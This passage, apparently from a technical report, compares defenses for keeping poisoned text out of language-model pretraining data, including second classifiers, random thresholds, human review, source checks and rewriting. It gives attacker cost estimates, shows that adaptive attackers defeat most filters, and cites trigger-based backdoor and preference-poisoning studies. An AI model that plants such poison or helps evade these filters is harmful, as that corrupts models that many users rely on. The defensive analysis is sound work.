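### Where a few human labels go furthest

People can still test the models that review documents. *Auto-Features* (2026), which used a language model to label car listings, recommends first trying the model on a sample of the human task and letting it work alone only if it agrees with people as much as they agree with one another. The sample also shows which cases the model handles badly.

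Even a small sample of human labels can expose a broken filter. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, had people label 100 Arabic web documents as good or bad and used the labels to test three fastText classifiers. On the half of the sample that came from Common Crawl's own extracted text, two of the classifiers were 94% and 92% accurate because nearly every document was bad, but neither correctly identified a single good one. On a balanced set of 52 documents, their accuracy was 54% and 65%, while the third classifier reached 90%. At 30 seconds per page, one person can label 100 documents in 50 minutes.

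Human labels could also replace the labels a classifier learns from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the classifiers' weakness to the language models that rated their training pages. At 30 seconds a page, people could rate all 460,000 of FineWeb-Edu's training pages in less than two person-years, under a twentieth of the work in the borderline queue. The improvement would apply to every document the classifier scores, including those far above the band. Training a classifier to judge truth instead of educational value would require reviewers to check facts, which would take about 38 person-years at ten minutes a page. A small classifier might still learn little from those labels, because true and false pages can use almost the same words.

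## Comparing and stacking the defenses at equal data loss

The calculated effort factor was 2.1 for a second classifier and 1.25 for a margin rule, but the second classifier would also discard far more good text. Discarding more text overall also removes more poison, so a fair comparison has to hold the loss of good text constant.

### Fixing the loss first

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) illustrates why defenses should be compared at equal data loss. In one of its tests, a filter discarded the half of a fine-tuning dataset that the model predicted worst, and removed 48% of the poisoned examples. An attacker would then need 1 / 0.52 = 1.9 times as many poisoned examples, slightly less than the factor of 2 expected from discarding half of the data at random.

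A simple correction is

gain over random discarding = effort factor × share of admitted good text that remains

A value of 1 means that the defense is no better than a coin toss. The filter above scores about 0.96.

For a fair test, the developer collects a sample of good documents without using the filter's scores, decides how many it is willing to lose, and tunes every defense to keep the same number. The hypothetical filter from earlier admits 600 of every 1,000 good documents, so a defense tuned to admit 540 loses 60 more, a clean loss of 6%. Someone playing the attacker then studies each defense and looks for text or host pages that work better against it. The same person needs equal time against the undefended filter, because the effort factor compares the best attack on each. The tester then counts placements per admitted document.

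This can be done by simulating placements in stored pages, as Graf and colleagues did, without posting anything on real websites. It takes a large sample because, at a pass rate of 1%, 10,000 simulated placements yield about 100 admitted documents, and chance alone could move that number to 80 or 120.

At equal data loss, a second classifier protects against planted comments about as well as discarding pages at random. The factor of 2.1 assumed that the classifier would reject 53% of pages with planted comments. But its score depends mostly on the host page, so it would also reject about 53% of similar pages with harmless comments. Its gain over random discarding is therefore 2.1 × 0.47, or about 1. If an attacker comments on good pages, no defense that scores whole pages can do much better than random discarding.

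### Why unadapted poison gives the wrong answer

The closest precedent for an equal-loss test on text is Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They set five filters to discard the most unusual 5% of each class of training data, and let an attacker add 3% poison. Existing attacks, which took no account of the filters, failed. At the same 5% loss, attacks designed around the filters raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

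Attackers could adapt quickly. One of the new attacks reached 17% error on the spam data in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while another needed 286 minutes. However, Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data and the test set, and attacked simple linear classifiers, so the error rates are weak evidence about language models.

An evaluation that includes an adaptive attack can still miss a defense's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, almost all of which had already been tested against an adaptive attack. They concluded that such testing can't be automated, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that make a finished model misbehave. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the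 time against most of the twelve defenses it tested, while the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the twelve.

Those attackers could retry immediately after a failure, which someone planting text for a closed corpus can't do. Their success rates therefore don't carry over to pretraining filters, though the warning about weak tests still applies.

Recent work on data filters is uneven in this respect. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a method for removing poisoned training examples and describes how an attacker might adapt to it, but leaves the test to future work. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test, comparing its filter for image-text pairs with other ways of removing the same amount of data. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, which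 corresponds to an effort factor of about 60. In stress tests, however, it missed some adaptive attacks and discarded clean data even when a dataset contained no poison.

No published study seems to test any of the four defenses on a pretraining filter against an adaptive attacker, though laboratories may have run such tests privately. The nearest public evidence is the GPT-4.1 experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which feedback from the filter did not significantly improve survival. That filter had none of the four defenses, and it was easy to pass in at least one case. A page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic, so better wording could not have improved its survival.

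### Every defense on one corpus

The following comparison is therefore illustrative, but it uses measured inputs where they exist. Suppose a billion documents reach the quality classifier and 100 million of them are good. The undefended filter admits 100 million documents, of which 60 million are good. It also admits 40 of every 1,000 planted documents, close to the 4% that HALFLIFE reports for comments.

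Each defense in the table keeps 540 of every 1,000 good documents. "Fixed poison" means text that the attacker wrote without knowing about the defense. The first two rows are controls.

| Defense | Clean loss | Effort factor, fixed poison | Effort factor, adaptive attacker | Extra computing or labor | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random discarding | 6% | 1.1 | 1.1 | Almost none | The attacker can't predict the draw |
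| Stricter threshold | 6% | 1.25 | 1.0 | None | The attacker can reach the higher score |
| Second classifier, both must admit | 6% | 2.0 | 1.0 if public, 1.25 if private | About 43 GPU hours | A private classifier still rejects a fifth of adapted text |
| Random threshold for each document | 6% | 1.3 | 1.0 | Almost none | The attacker can write above the whole range |
| Secret threshold | 6% | 1.25 | 1.0 | None | The attacker aims above every plausible value |
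| Margin rule, 1,000 copies | 6% | 1.25 | 1.0 | 13,000 to 32,000 GPU hours | It acts like a stricter threshold |
| Borderline review | 6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | At least 167,000 hours of reading | The attacker can score above the band |

The computing figures are based on the speeds that Godey and colleagues reported for their transformer and Huang and colleagues reported for voting, applied to the 100 million admitted documents. The reading time assumes 30 seconds for each of the 20 million good documents in the band and leaves out the bad ones. All the pass rates for planted text under a defense are assumptions.

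Borderline review saved good text in the earlier example, keeping 680 good documents and 35 planted ones. To compare it at equal data loss, the developer can raise the threshold until 540 good documents remain. If each increase that removes a tenth of the remaining good text also removes a fifth of the remaining planted documents, as in the stricter-threshold row, about 21 planted documents are left.

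The second classifier's row is probably optimistic. Based on the overlap Su and colleagues measured, requiring documents to pass both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers at their usual thresholds would leave only 94 to 134 of the 600 good documents. To keep 540, the developer would have to make the second classifier very lenient, and it might then let through more than half of the fixed poison.

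Against fixed poison, every defense matches or beats the stricter threshold. Against an adaptive attacker, only random discarding and a private classifier still have any effect, and random discarding needs no model. The private classifier's factor of 1.25 depends entirely on how much text written for the public classifiers also gets past the private one. If half of that text got past, the factor would be 2. This share is the entry in the table most worth measuring, and a developer could measure it in a few days.

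The last column also shows when the pessimistic figures would be wrong. If rewriting takes a lot of resources, a random threshold can make it not worth doing. If the attacker has to preserve an existing text, certificates rule out evading the filter with the smallest edits.

### Stacking

A developer could run a second classifier, a random threshold and borderline review one after another. If their failures were independent, the effort factors for fixed poison would multiply:

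2.0 × 1.33 × 1.9 = about 5

Losses of good text also accumulate. If each of the three stages independently keeps 90% of the good documents it receives, together they keep 0.9³ = 72.9% of the original 600, or 437. The clean loss would then be 16%, compared with 6% for a single stage.

Multiplying the stages' factors fails when the stages let through the same documents, and an adaptive attacker looks for text that passes every stage. With the table's adaptive figures, the stack of three has a factor of 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.25. This is worse than discarding documents at random, which would give 1 / 0.729 = 1.37 for the same loss of good text.

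Holding the total loss at 6% makes stacking less attractive even against fixed poison. To combine a second classifier with a stricter threshold, the developer has to loosen both until each keeps about 95% of the good text. Suppose that the exchange rate between lost text and rejected poison stays constant for each defense. Their factors then fall to the square roots of 2.0 and 1.25, and the combination gives

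1.41 × 1.12 = 1.58

The second classifier alone gave 2.0 for the same data loss. Stacking helps only if each defense rejects the easiest poison first, achieving most of its effect before it discards much good text. That is plausible for a classifier that recognises one kind of poison, and a developer can check it by measuring each defense at several settings.

#### The order of the stages

If every stage can only reject documents, the order doesn't change which ones survive, but it can greatly change the bill. Suppose stage A costs a per document and passes a share p of documents, while stage B costs b and passes a share q, whichever runs first. Running A first is cheaper when

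a / (1 − p) < b / (1 − q)

In other words, the stage with the lowest cost per rejected document should run first.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that handles 97 billion unfiltered documents. Voting on 1,000 thinned copies of each would take roughly 13 to 31 million GPU hours at the speeds above, or a tenth of that if a fast classifier first rejected nine documents in ten. The Beam pipeline attaches classifier scores to every document early on, so that later stages can use them flexibly. That makes sense for fast classifiers, but voting would take far too much compute to run on every document.

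Human review costs even more. At 17 cents per page, reviewing the 20 million documents in the example costs 3.4 million dollars. If a second classifier first rejected half of them, the review would cost 1.7 million dollars, and running the classifier would cost under a hundred dollars. However, if reviewers make the final decision and can restore rejected documents, they may readmit planted text that an earlier stage had caught, so the order of the stages then affects security as well as cost.

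### When placements are cheap and when they are scarce

How much an effort factor matters depends on what each placement costs. If each attempt to post a comment costs a tenth of a cent, a guess for automated posting, the 6,300 attempts needed to get 250 documents in cost about 6 dollars. A defense with a factor of 10, far better than anything in the adaptive column, would raise that to 63 dollars. With a clean loss of 6%, the developer would lose six million good documents to add 57 dollars to the attacker's costs.

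A defense would have to multiply the attacker's cost by about 1,600 to raise it to 10,000 dollars. Even the factor of 60 from TraceGuard's tests on unadapted poison would raise the cost to only about 380 dollars.

Scarce placements change the result completely. Imagine an attacker who can publish only on a few reputable sites and has room for 400 documents there. If the undefended filter admits 80% of them, 320 get in, more than the 250 needed. A factor of 2 cuts that to 160, and the attack fails however much money the attacker has. In general, a defense with effort factor F stops an attacker whose supply of placements lies between

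n / p and F × n / p

where n is the number of documents needed and p the undefended pass rate. Here the range runs from 313 to 625.

Pages on reputable sites probably score well above the threshold, so defenses that rely on the quality score may have factors close to 1 for those pages. An attacker short of placements is easier to stop, but a quality filter is poorly suited to stopping one.

### Checks on the source

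Another defense is to make placements scarce or expensive. If requiring an account raised the price of a comment from a tenth of a cent to 10 cents, the 6,300 attempts would cost 630 dollars, and no good text would be lost. Website owners decide whether to require accounts, but a developer can take their choice into consideration. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages whose forms accept posts from anyone.

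They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages, and about 23% of the pages in their breakdown by platform accept posts without an account. By these figures, dropping every page with comments open to such posts would remove roughly 0.8% of the crawl. The attacker would have to move to pages that require an account, where each placement costs more. Removing only the comments would discard even less, though some comment sections contain useful answers.

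Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added user text as riskier, so that a planted comment doesn't pass the filter just because the host page scores well. But this also treats honest readers' new comments as riskier, and a page the crawler sees for the first time has no earlier snapshot to compare.

Advertising shows how effective a barrier before the classifier can be. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automatically placed ad units in Common Crawl and found no text ads, because the archive stores pages before their scripts load the ads. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, the extracted output contained no text written by advertisers. The way browsers isolate ads blocks that route completely, without discarding any good text.

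Source checks are weaker against whole websites that an attacker owns. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking either the source or the correctness of the content, but only correctness checks, such as testing whether the functions in a page exist, help with an unfamiliar site.

### Rewriting the documents

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This can destroy poison that depends on exact wording, whatever score the filter gave the page. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned documents that had already passed the filters.

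| Poison | Share that survived rewriting | Implied effort factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 83 |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | 1.0% | 100 |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% | 15 |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% | 1.5 |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, usually without their trigger. These results are again for fixed poison, so the high factors could fall once attackers expected the rewriting. The low factor for false or slanted claims is more reliable, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to preserve a claim.

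Rewriting protects the model only if the new text replaces the old. Su and colleagues added 1.9 trillion tokens of generated text to 4.4 trillion original ones, so any poison in the originals would remain. They also didn't check whether the rewritten text was accurate, and an unreliable rewriting model could add errors.

Rewriting a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model, and its Wikipedia-style versions of low-quality pages were about 83% as long as the originals. By the usual rules of thumb (two operations per parameter for each token read or written, six for each token in training), rewriting a corpus this way takes about as many operations as training an 8-billion-parameter model on it once. It would add about 10% to the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same corpus.

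Some poison survives even thorough paraphrasing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers from another model instructed to love a particular country, person or religion. They first removed every visible reference to the subject, but the trained models still picked up the preference. None of the eleven defenses they applied to the data reliably stopped this, including paraphrasing every answer. But the attack's strength depended on the poison's share of the data, and most of their datasets were entirely poison. A few hundred such documents among billions would probably have no effect.
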